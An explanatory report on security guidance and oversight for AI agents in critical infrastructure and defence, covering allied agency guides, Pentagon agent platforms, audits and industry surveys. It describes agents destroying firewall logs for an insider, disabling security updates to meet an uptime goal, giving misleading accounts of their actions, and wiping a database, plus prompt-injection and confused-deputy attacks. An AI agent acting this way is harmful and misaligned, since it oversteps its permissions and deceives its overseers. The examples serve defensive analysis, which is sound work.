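# Secure-by-design deployment of agentic AI in critical infrastructure and defence

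## What agentic AI, operational technology and "secure by design" mean

Agentic AI is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), plans a series of steps and carries them out through other programs, with little human intervention. Each such system is called an agent. Armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure both use agents. Critical infrastructure means the power, water, transport, health and other systems whose failure would endanger public safety, the economy or national security. "Secure by design" is the principle that a product's maker builds security in from the start rather than relying on customers to add it later. Governments adopted the principle with ordinary software in mind, and it applies only partly to agents because of how they work.

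### The parts of an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives a good working description of an AI agent. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote the 2026 guide with counterparts in four allied countries. The agent's central part is the model, which takes in text and produces an answer, a plan, or a request to run another program, also as text. Those other programs, such as an email client or a patch installer, are the agent's tools. Memory holds notes from earlier steps. Data sources, such as company documents or a web search, supply outside material. Credentials, usually secret keys or tokens, prove the agent's identity to other systems and so determine what it may do there. Triggers, such as an incoming message, start the agent. Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a job.

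One of the agencies' scenarios provides a request to follow through these parts. An organisation sets up an agent to install security patches on company devices and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider then asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs, the record of network traffic that an investigator would want to see.

The message is the trigger. The agent's software places it in the model's context window, the text the model works from at any one moment, along with the agent's standing instructions, any relevant notes from memory and perhaps a list of devices from a data source. The model then writes a two-item plan. So far the plan is only text and has changed nothing in the outside world. With an ordinary chatbot, even a bad plan would have no effect until a person acted on it.

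Then the model issues a tool call, a structured request to run a particular program on particular files. The tool runs with the agent's credentials, which the file system accepts, and deletes the logs. With this call, an error becomes an action. The file system checked whether the agent may delete the logs, but nothing checked whether the insider may, and in the scenario the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. The result of the call then goes back into the context window, and the next step builds on it.

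This can go wrong without an attacker. The agencies also describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they cause reboots. It would do so with the same tools and credentials used for the insider's request. Testing helps less than one might expect, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. The model's output is partly random and the surrounding context changes, so one safe run is only modest evidence that the next will be safe.

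### Least privilege, prompt injection and the confused deputy

Three security terms come up constantly in writing about agents.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. For example, a calendar assistant working for one employee should be able to open only that employee's meetings. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite a bot that can open everyone's meetings as a typical case of overly broad access.

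In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as instructions. For example, an attacker can hide commands in a phishing email, and an agent that monitors the inbox may follow them and download malware.

A confused deputy is a trusted agent that is misused by someone who has fewer access rights than it does. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, sends the agent carefully worded requests, and gets it to alter contracts and approve payments that the attacker could not have approved directly.

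The fraud in the procurement case also takes longer to spot because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, which makes the audit logs look legitimate. Least privilege would not have stopped the attacker from getting in, but it would have limited what there was to steal. It matters more for agents than for most software because it still limits the damage when an attacker has manipulated the model.

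### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Information technology (IT) handles data, such as billing records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, including industrial control systems, building management systems and fire controls. A fault in an OT controller can therefore have physical effects, such as opening a valve. OT also tends to run on older equipment with strict timing requirements, which an AI system may be too slow to meet.

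This distinction leads to a second, between functional safety and cybersecurity. The main official text is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which works to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure from hackers. In that text, "safety" always means functional safety, which is when the systems controlling a physical process operate correctly, so that the process does not kill or injure anyone or damage property or the environment. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it.

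Safety and security can fail separately. An agent with valid credentials could cause a generator to run beyond its limits by giving an engineer false readings, which would be a safety failure without any intruder or security breach. A thief who copies a dam's engineering drawings breaches security but doesn't make the dam less safe, at least for now.

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels, from machinery at the bottom to corporate offices at the top. CISA and its partners use the model to show where AI fits, treating levels 4 and 5 together.

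| Purdue level | What sits there | An AI use at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators and other devices that touch the physical process | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Controllers that regulate a process automatically | A small pre-trained model on the controller detects local anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or production line | A predictive model picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
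| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee the site, and "historians", which store past process data | A predictive model forecasts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | The IT systems that run the business | LLMs and agents improve business workflows |

Predictive models, which learn from sensor data to forecast or classify, mostly work at levels 0 to 3. LLMs mostly work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. If this division held everywhere, LLM-based agents would run only in office systems, at some distance from the physical plant.

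It describes typical practice, though, and that practice may not last. Vendors already sell OT devices with built-in AI, some of which need an internet connection to work, and the agencies expect increasingly sophisticated devices that use AI for engineering and for modifying control. Purdue levels also classify software by where it runs, not by what it can reach. An agent on an office server is effectively at level 2 if it has a working password for a level 2 control system and a network route to it.

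### Where "secure by design" came from

The government campaign for secure by design began in April 2023 with *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which CISA issued with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and seven agencies from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The agencies complained that manufacturers shipped vulnerable products, fixed the flaws after customers had installed them, and left customers to apply the patches at their own expense.

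The agencies asked makers to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes and to be open about flaws, for example by publishing complete and accurate vulnerability records. They also wanted senior executives to treat product security as a business goal and commit people and money to it, since engineers alone cannot decide to delay a release. Their technical advice included using programming languages that rule out common memory errors, a threat model specific to each product, and a "software bill of materials", which lists the product's components. The agencies accepted that all this might raise development costs and that flaws would remain. But they argued that removing one root cause would remove many flaws at once, because a large share of vulnerabilities comes from a fairly small set of causes.

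The same text calls for products to be "secure by default", meaning that they resist the most common attacks out of the box, at no extra charge. The agencies compared this to seatbelts, which every new car has. Products should not share a universal default password, and should include good audit logs for free.

Many products come with a "hardening guide", a list of settings that the customer must change to make the product secure. Plenty of customers never learn that the guide exists, and attackers can use it to find weak points. The agencies wanted makers to write a "loosening guide" instead, which starts from a locked-down product and explains the risk of relaxing each setting. An agent built this way would come with almost no permissions and a plain explanation of the risk of adding each one.

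Under "secure by demand", buyers put the same pressure on makers. The *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024), published by CISA and the FBI, lists questions to ask a maker before purchase, and advises buyers to write security requirements into contracts and keep assessing the product afterwards. It notes that buyers often check a supplier's enterprise security (how well the company protects its own offices and networks) but neglect product security (how well the product resists attack). A later edition is written for OT buyers.

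Secure defaults, free logs and component lists carry over easily to agents, but the removal of whole classes of flaw does not, at least not yet. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into an input field such as a web form. Makers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command. An LLM has no equally firm separation, because instructions and data both reach it as text in the same context window. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend input checks and prompt injection filters, but say only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Whoever decides what the agent can access therefore takes on some of the burden that secure by design was meant to lift from customers.

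CISA's secure-by-design campaign was voluntary from the beginning. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described it as a precursor to the Biden administration's push to make software makers liable for vulnerabilities in their products. In May 2024, 68 software makers pledged measurable progress on seven goals within a year, according to Security Magazine's *CISA announces secure by design pledges from leading tech providers* (2024). Some 300 firms had signed by April 2025, when Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two officials leading the initiative, resigned. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) described its future as uncertain. CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, told CyberScoop that the agency's approaches would "evolve" but its commitment to the principles remained firm.

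Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had since undergone sweeping staff and funding cuts and that its role had diminished. CISA published a new four-year strategy in October 2026, and Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026) described the agency as still recovering from the loss of staff.

Lord and Zabierek have meanwhile taken the idea outside government, launching a nonprofit on 9 November 2026. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue that AI tools are now exposing defects that have sat in shipped code for years. They accept the advice that operators should patch faster and deploy AI against AI, but say it makes the people downstream work ever harder to deal with defects they did not create. By "safety" they mean something close to security, as CISA did in 2023,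 whereas the OT guidance of 2025 uses the word in its engineering sense. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, credits the pair with helping to persuade hundreds of companies to sign the pledge. Recruiting so many companies is an achievement, but the number of signatures is weak evidence of how secure their products are.

### The two official texts on AI

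Two of the texts already introduced serve as the benchmark for deployments in infrastructure and defence. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote the OT principles of 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The principles are for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and cover predictive models and LLMs as well as agents. BP and several technology and security firms, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, contributed.

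Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. NSA (2026) announced its release on 30 April 2026 and named the defence sector among its intended readers. The guidance covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the OT principles for governance in OT.

Neither text is binding, so an operator can disregard both unless a law or contract requires the same measures. CISA and its partners state that all actions under the OT principles are voluntary. The 2026 guide describes its material as general in nature and disclaims liability for reliance on it.

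The 2026 guide sorts the dangers of agents into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more access than its task needs, so that a single compromise does outsized damage.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices at set-up, such as a permission that the system checks once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that reach a goal by a route nobody intended, give misleading accounts of their actions, or follow an attacker's instructions.
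- Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and outside data, along which one fault or false output can spread.
- Accountability risks arise because long chains of automated decisions, with bulky and fragmented logs, make it hard to establish what caused an action and who answers for it.

The agencies' main conclusion from these is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They add that nobody should give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They base this caution on the current state of the field, and advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They do not list low-risk tasks, so each organisation has to decide which tasks qualify.

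The limit in the OT principles is narrower and blunter. CISA and its partners write that LLMs and similar systems "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they may not be reliable enough and can fabricate plausible but false information. This applies to any LLM, whether or not it is part of an agent. The limit does not rule out an LLM that summarises maintenance records, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose summary an engineer relies on when deciding whether to shut down a plant.

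The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners begin their guide by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities". This can be reconciled with advice to keep agents to low-risk work if the agents' own tasks are modest, such as filing maintenance paperwork for a radar station.

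## How armed forces use agents, and how much checking there is

Staff at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have built more than 100,000 agents for routine paperwork on unclassified networks. The department is also developing agents that search intelligence and offer commanders targeting options. Officials mostly quote counts of users and agents, which show how quickly the department has moved but very little about how well the agents work.

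### Office agents on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the department's platform for commercial AI models. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed the whole department to encourage its use. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that some employees had already seen a pop-up inviting them to try the tool and wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test.

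The doubts about GenAI.mil didn't last. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that the number of AI users had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million, all using it "every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). "Every day" is probably too strong, because in the same month the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which set up the platform, wrote that over 1.6 million people "have used" it, which suggests a count of everyone who has ever logged in (CDAO, 2026). The total reached almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). In September a senior official gave a figure of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). A weekly count is much better evidence of regular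 use, and this one would mean that more than half the workforce, which officials put at 3 to 3.5 million, now uses the platform.

OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over contract terms stopped it (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

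The Department of War introduced agents in March 2026 with Agent Designer, a Gemini tool that builds an agent from a plain-language description. The department offered it to all 3 million personnel and stressed in *Launch of Agent Designer* that they did not need to know how to code. It suggested that operators could generate after-action reports, analysts could turn images into memos, and comptrollers could analyse financial data. Users can also share an agent with their team "for immediate deployment". The notice mentions no review between building an agent and sharing it, though it is only a paragraph long.

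In less than five weeks, staff used the tool to build over 103,000 agents and ran more than 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense for *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks*. A session is one use of one agent by one person. The average is about 11 sessions per agent, but the typical agent had fewer, because a popular one can have thousands in a week. If 100 popular agents had 5,000 sessions each, for example, the rest would average about six. Many of the agents were probably experiments that somebody tried a few times and dropped.

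The official also said that the platform was averaging about 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent. But the total of 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks comes to at least 220,000 a week, so either use slowed after the first rush or the two figures cover different things.

Later counts are even harder to reconcile. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told a House subcommittee in May that the platform had "deployed" over 60,000 agents (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). That figure may exclude agents that were built but never used, but in June CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of deployed agents. The reported number of sessions also seems to have fallen. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a LinkedIn post by the department's research and engineering office that gave a total of 870,000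 in May. A running total cannot fall, so the post was either out of date or used a different definition.

So the figure of 100,000 agents overstates how much work the department has handed over. It is a better guide to how much checking is needed, because reviewers can't know in advance which of the 103,000 agents will become popular, and an unused agent may keep its documents and instructions until somebody starts it again. It would help to start with one agreed count of the agents.

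### Whether the office work is low-risk

The most popular agents draft standard documents, and a human user is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. Some may barely count as agents. The department's notice describes them as "custom AI assistants", and an assistant with a standing instruction and a few attached files is much like a chatbot with a saved prompt. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, a patching agent deleted firewall logs. An agent that can only write drafts cannot do that, so much of the work on GenAI.mil looks like a sensible place to start.

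The platform is authorised at Impact Level 5, which, as Vincent explains, covers environments for sensitive, non-public, unclassified data. The allied guide on agents recommends using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The NSA, which co-wrote the guide, is part of the Defense Department. Agent Designer was already running when the guide came out on 30 April, but the department has expanded the platform since then.

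Officials also cite the authorisation as evidence of safety. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said that it demonstrates "rigorous security controls" for handling the department's information. The authorisation is good evidence about where the data are stored and who can access them, but weak evidence about whether an agent that a logistics officer built summarises a contract correctly.

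One popular type of draft, the "staff estimate", sets out what an operation would require. Stanley told Congress that agents on the platform also give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. An error in either could mislead an officer planning an operation, even though the agent never connects to a classified network. Impact levels sort systems by the sensitivity of their data, so they are little help to a reviewer judging how much harm a wrong answer could do.

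### Agents that inform commanders

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to bring commercial AI onto its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Good Morning America (2026) counted seven, without Oracle. The department said that the technology would "augment warfighter decision-making", a very different use from writing after-action reports. The agreements don't show how many agents work on these networks, because the models could also be used as chatbots.

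The clearest example of agents in operations is Agent Network, which the US Department of War announced on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads it with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Contractors include Palantir, which also supplies the Maven targeting system, and Lumbra, whose software coordinates AI tools. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds".

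The same release says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This rules out an agent that picks a target and attacks it without anyone's approval, but the word "autonomously" leaves room for agents that propose, rank and recommend targets, as long as a person makes the choice. That seems to be roughly the plan. In CDAO's *Organization*, the office promises "initial targeting agents within the first year", and MeriTalk lists predictive targeting among the intended uses.

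Two weeks before the announcement, Michael had described a more limited role for AI. He said, in remarks that DefenseScoop reported, that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI" and that AI then helps to decide when to strike, given the weather and the position of friendly forces. An agent that supplies targeting options is involved earlier in the process. It influences which options a commander considers, and the commander may have no way of noticing one that it missed.

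Some critics doubt that the technology can do this. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. An LLM performs a limited number of operations for each token, the word or piece of a word that it processes. If a task needs more computation than the available tokens allow, Sikka argues, the model must make something up. The limit is real for a model working alone, but an agent can use its tools to pass a heavy calculation to an ordinary program. It also doesn't follow from the argument that sorting intelligence reports exceeds the limit.

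Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, raised a more practical worry in the same article. He has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but also knows of a company whose agent wiped a live database. He thinks the danger is a confident agent with no log and no person accountable for it. This applies fairly well to targeting. If an agent crashes, people go back to their usual methods, but they may not challenge an option that is plausible but wrong, especially if they are using the agent to save time.

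The department is extending some of its AI work to allies. Stanley told Congress that the CDAO and US European Command had built a digital environment that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine. They also built a shared registry for weapons, training and logistics. He described neither as agentic, but said the two bodies were now developing an "agentic warfighting" initiative to help with decisions and automate processes. Neither the US figures nor the allied advice on agents shows what other countries' armed forces do. The NSA signed that advice, but its signature evidently did not settle what the Pentagon would do.

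### Training, review and the pressure to use the tools

With Agent Designer, an ordinary employee often writes an agent's instructions and chooses its documents, and the same employee is supposed to notice when a draft is wrong. Training therefore matters more than it would for a word processor.

The department offers free training to everyone, but few people have had it. Stanley reported in May that over 30,000 personnel had received training, equal to about 2.5% of the 1.2 million users. Parameter, a stock-market news site, had given a lower figure of 26,000, or about 2%, in March. Stanley's figure is more reliable because it comes from the responsible official's written evidence to Congress. By June, according to DefenseScoop, 50,000 people had signed up and there was a waiting list. Even if all of them finished the course, they would be only about 3% of that month's 1.5 million users.

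These percentages probably understate the training somewhat, because parts of the armed forces run their own sessions. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes one at an Air Force base that attracted more people than it had room for, so interest does not seem to be lacking. The Marine Corps' AI lead told MeriTalk that wider adoption would depend more on training and leadership than on technology.

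What the courses teach matters as well as how many people take them. When it launched GenAI.mil, the CDAO said the sessions were meant to build confidence in using AI and help staff realise its full potential. People who review an agent's work also need some distrust of it and an understanding of risks such as prompt injection. DefenseScoop reported that some users and outside experts had concerns early on about a lack of rigorous training and evaluation before the rollout.

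Michael played down the risk in June, telling his audience that GenAI.mil had guardrails and clear written policies. He compared it to a web browser, which staff could also misuse and which also comes with rules. The comparison works for a user who looks up something forbidden, but it fits less well when an agent carries out several steps by itself or takes instructions from a file somebody else wrote, because things can then go wrong even if the user has followed every rule.

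Human review is the main safeguard for drafts, but it takes up staff time that agents are meant to save. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation programme and that the remaining staff were under pressure to use GenAI.mil. He gave the example of a depleted team that used the platform to write a report requested by Congress and told him it was their best in five years (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*). They may be right, but they were judging their own work. Michael has likewise said that AI can cut the time needed to draft a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Some of those 200 hours were presumably spent reading the source documents, and a reviewer who has not read them is less likely to catch mistakes.

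There is little evidence on the quality of the work, although such evidence might settle the matter. Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, concluded that it was not yet clear whether the work was any good.

Robert Malpass, a deputy chief in the CDAO, praised a department test team that he said was working tirelessly on *how* to evaluate the safety and reliability of work that involves AI. This suggests that the team was still developing its methods after the agents had gone into use. Malpass also said he was on "team 'Go Fast'", in line with the department's January 2026 strategy, which puts speed first. An intelligence security official with no direct connection to Agent Network told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent was performing was a major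 challenge, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

### The audit of Responsible AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed the offices responsible for governance. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and turned them into a plan with 64 lines of effort in 2022. Under the plan, the CDAO provides guidance, and the individual services and agencies carry out the work.

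The auditors surveyed ten of these components between 12 June and 14 August 2025: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI, and these uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) give the main results.

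| What components reported about their chosen use | Out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps in guidance to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 (the other 4 had not) |
| Had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

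It is evidently easier to set up oversight bodies than to carry out the oversight. The four components that had not identified any operational risks are the most worrying, since it is hard to monitor a system for risks that nobody has written down. Some respondents also described obstacles beyond their control. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where operational agents would often run. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models.

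The sample was only ten uses, and GAO warned that the results do not represent the whole department. The survey also closed about four months before GenAI.mil opened and seven months before Agent Designer appeared, so the results cannot cover the agents that staff have built since.

CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, but they thought the true total was probably higher. A use case is a scenario in which the department uses AI, such as detecting objects in drone video, so a single entry could cover thousands of agents. Even a complete list of use cases would not necessarily show what each agent on GenAI.mil does.

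The findings about the central offices do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to compare problems and practices, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said other work, including a toolkit for generative AI, had taken priority. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, struggled to get information about other components' practices while it built its own governance structure. The council has resumed meeting, but GAO found that it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. Bot Mutiny quotes the auditors' view that the council could lapse again.

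The CDAO's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The ten posts included one for an AI ethicist. Officials said that the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. Two months later, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort remained incomplete. Even a full staff of ten could not inspect 103,000 agents, but it could write the rules and build the tools that others might use to inspect them.

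According to GAO, officials described the division's task as speeding up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while "streamlining" policy and regulatory barriers. The CDAO as a whole is responsible both for spreading AI through the department and for overseeing its responsible use. Combining these roles has an advantage, since the people who run a platform know it best. But when a deadline for new agents conflicts with a safety review, the same office has to weigh the two, and it is easier to measure whether a deadline was met than whether a system is safe.

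In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO down a level, from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes this as "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the CDAO's predecessor, thought the force would take the move to mean that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected it to speed up the path from laboratory to battlefield. The supporters seem closer to right on adoption so far, since GenAI.mil opened four months later and spread very fast. The vacancies fit Shanahan's reading better, at least on oversight.

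GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's workforce needs. The department agreed to both by email, but EconoTimes noted that GAO listed both as open and set no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations that remained open in May 2026. One of these was to set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department said in 2024 that it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and needed more money.

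The audit covered guidance, implementation and oversight. Its survey of officials about their procedures can show that the department has few people in place to find out how often an agent makes mistakes, or whether any agent has failed in use, but it cannot establish either.

### The cuts at the operational test office

In a separate check, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapon systems work under realistic conditions before the forces rely on them. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and drop any functions that duplicated others or that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) examined what happened after the order.

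The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025. After the cuts, the officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they were covering more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They said this raised the risk of weapons reaching the forces with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning flaws that nobody has recorded. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and a loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee tests involving classified information. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but concluded that it had reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

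The armed services increasingly use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", and the officers also feared that the services could choose it to avoid some of the usual tests. GAO did not report this as an established practice. In June, the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

GAO examined the office's structure and its capacity to oversee weapon programmes, rather than AI agents, and its findings do not show that a poorly tested agent has reached anyone. The office would presumably never review most GenAI.mil agents anyway, because drafting tools are not weapon systems. Agent Network is a harder case because it feeds directly into targeting. The Department of War has promised it "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and use, but has not said who will do this work. If the operational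 test office is given some of it, the work will go to staff who, according to GAO, already have more than they can handle.

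## How infrastructure operators use agents, and how much checking there is

Infrastructure operators seem to use AI agents mainly to read documents and watch networks for intruders, rather than to control plant equipment. In a July 2026 survey of industrial companies, 5% of respondents had an agent in production for a security task and another 16% were trying one out. The evidence is patchy, because it comes largely from surveys sponsored by security companies, and most of the questions were about AI in general.

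### A document reader at a grid operator

PJM Interconnection, which coordinates the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, uses an AI tool to help review the applications that developers must submit to connect new power plants. As part of this process, PJM studies how each plant would affect the grid. In April, PJM (2026) announced that 811 projects had applied in the first round of a redesigned process, and that the tool, HyperQ from Google's Tapestry project, was already helping with the reviews. According to PJM, HyperQ picks out sections of documents that need a closer look and helps to assess them.

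It is debatable whether HyperQ is an agent. PJM calls it "AI-enabled", while a Google-sponsored article in Latitude Media calls it "agentic" and says it checks applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes instead of the usual weeks. According to the article, HyperQ compares each application with PJM's requirements, such as company letterhead and handwritten signatures, and flags errors. A model could do that by following a fixed checklist, without planning, so "agentic" may overstate what it does.

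Either way, HyperQ belongs with the office systems at Purdue levels 4 and 5. It reads and advises, and PJM describes no connection to the equipment that runs the grid. PJM does not say in its announcements who approves HyperQ's findings, but the phrase "for further review" suggests that a staff member does.

The main risk is that HyperQ will miss a faulty schematic, because engineers may not check what it does not flag. A false alarm matters less, since an engineer will look at the document and see that nothing is wrong. To find out how often HyperQ misses faults, PJM would need engineers to read a sample of the sections it did not flag.

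By August, 715 of the 811 projects had qualified for study, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). The announcement does not report how many of the other 96 had problems that HyperQ helped find. PJM expects the tool to shorten its studies and plans to evaluate its impact throughout this first cycle. Each project's review in the cycle should take one to two years.

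Evaluating HyperQ will be difficult because the new process also requires up-front deposits and proof that the developer controls the site. These requirements should weed out speculative projects, so reviews might speed up even if HyperQ did not help. A PJM spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was difficult to compare the new reviews with earlier ones.

A cleaner test would be to run the tool on old applications that engineers had already reviewed. Software from Pearl Street did something similar with a large connection study that had taken another grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, two years by hand. It reproduced the study in 10 days with largely similar results, according to a letter from a federal energy commissioner reported by Utility Dive. The letter describes automation software, which is not necessarily an agent, but an agent could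 be tested the same way.

PJM's documents are a poor guide to water companies, railways, telephone networks or nuclear plants, where the equipment and rules are different. The Purdue table in the OT principles doesn't show which uses of AI are already in place, because CISA and its partners list "established and potential" uses together. Their level 3 examples include a system that recommends actions to plant operators. An LLM agent in that role would still only advise, but an operator in a hurry might follow mistaken advice, which could affect the machinery within minutes.

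### Surveys of industrial security staff

Nozomi Networks' press release *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a Takepoint Research survey of industrial companies, in which 5% had agents for OT cybersecurity in production and 16% had them in pilots. The figures exclude agents used for other work, such as scheduling maintenance. Nozomi and BlastWave, which both sell OT security products, sponsored the survey with the trade publication Industrial Cyber. The press release gives neither the sample size nor the exact wording of the questions.

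Broader questions produce much higher numbers. In the same survey, 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning some form of AI for OT security. Claroty's *58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has Impacted Operational Environments*, an October 2026 release from another security vendor, reports that 70% of the 2,000 managers surveyed by Sapio Research said AI was in use in their operational environments. The managers worked in 16 industries, and all had some say in technology purchases. "AI" could cover many kinds of system here. CISA and its partners point out that engineers have used machine learning in critical infrastructure for many years, so a manager could truthfully answer yes because of an old model that predicts when a bearing will wear out.

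The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, polled 696 practitioners for its 2026 survey of industrial control systems. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that a third were deploying AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages, a category that again includes much software that is not an agent. The surveys provide more evidence of how well prepared these organisations are. SANS also questioned a smaller group of security leaders, and *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) compared their answers with the practitioners'.

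| Check or preparation | Share that had it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Formal map of which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity | 11.9% | Nozomi Networks |
| Great confidence in the controls that protect AI tools, because of testing | 7.6% | Nozomi Networks |
| Full visibility of attacks across IT and OT | 13% | Muncaster |
| Routine technical tests of OT security | 14% (leaders only) | Zorz |
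| Tests of resilience plans at least once a year | 29% | Zorz |
| OT cyber resilience fully included in business continuity and recovery plans | 16% | Zorz |

The most worrying figure for agents is the 11.9% of respondents who had a formal map. About 21% of Takepoint's respondents had an agent in a pilot or in production. If both percentages cover the same people, at least 9% of respondents had an agent but no formal map, even if everyone with a map also had an agent. That is more than four in ten of those with an agent.

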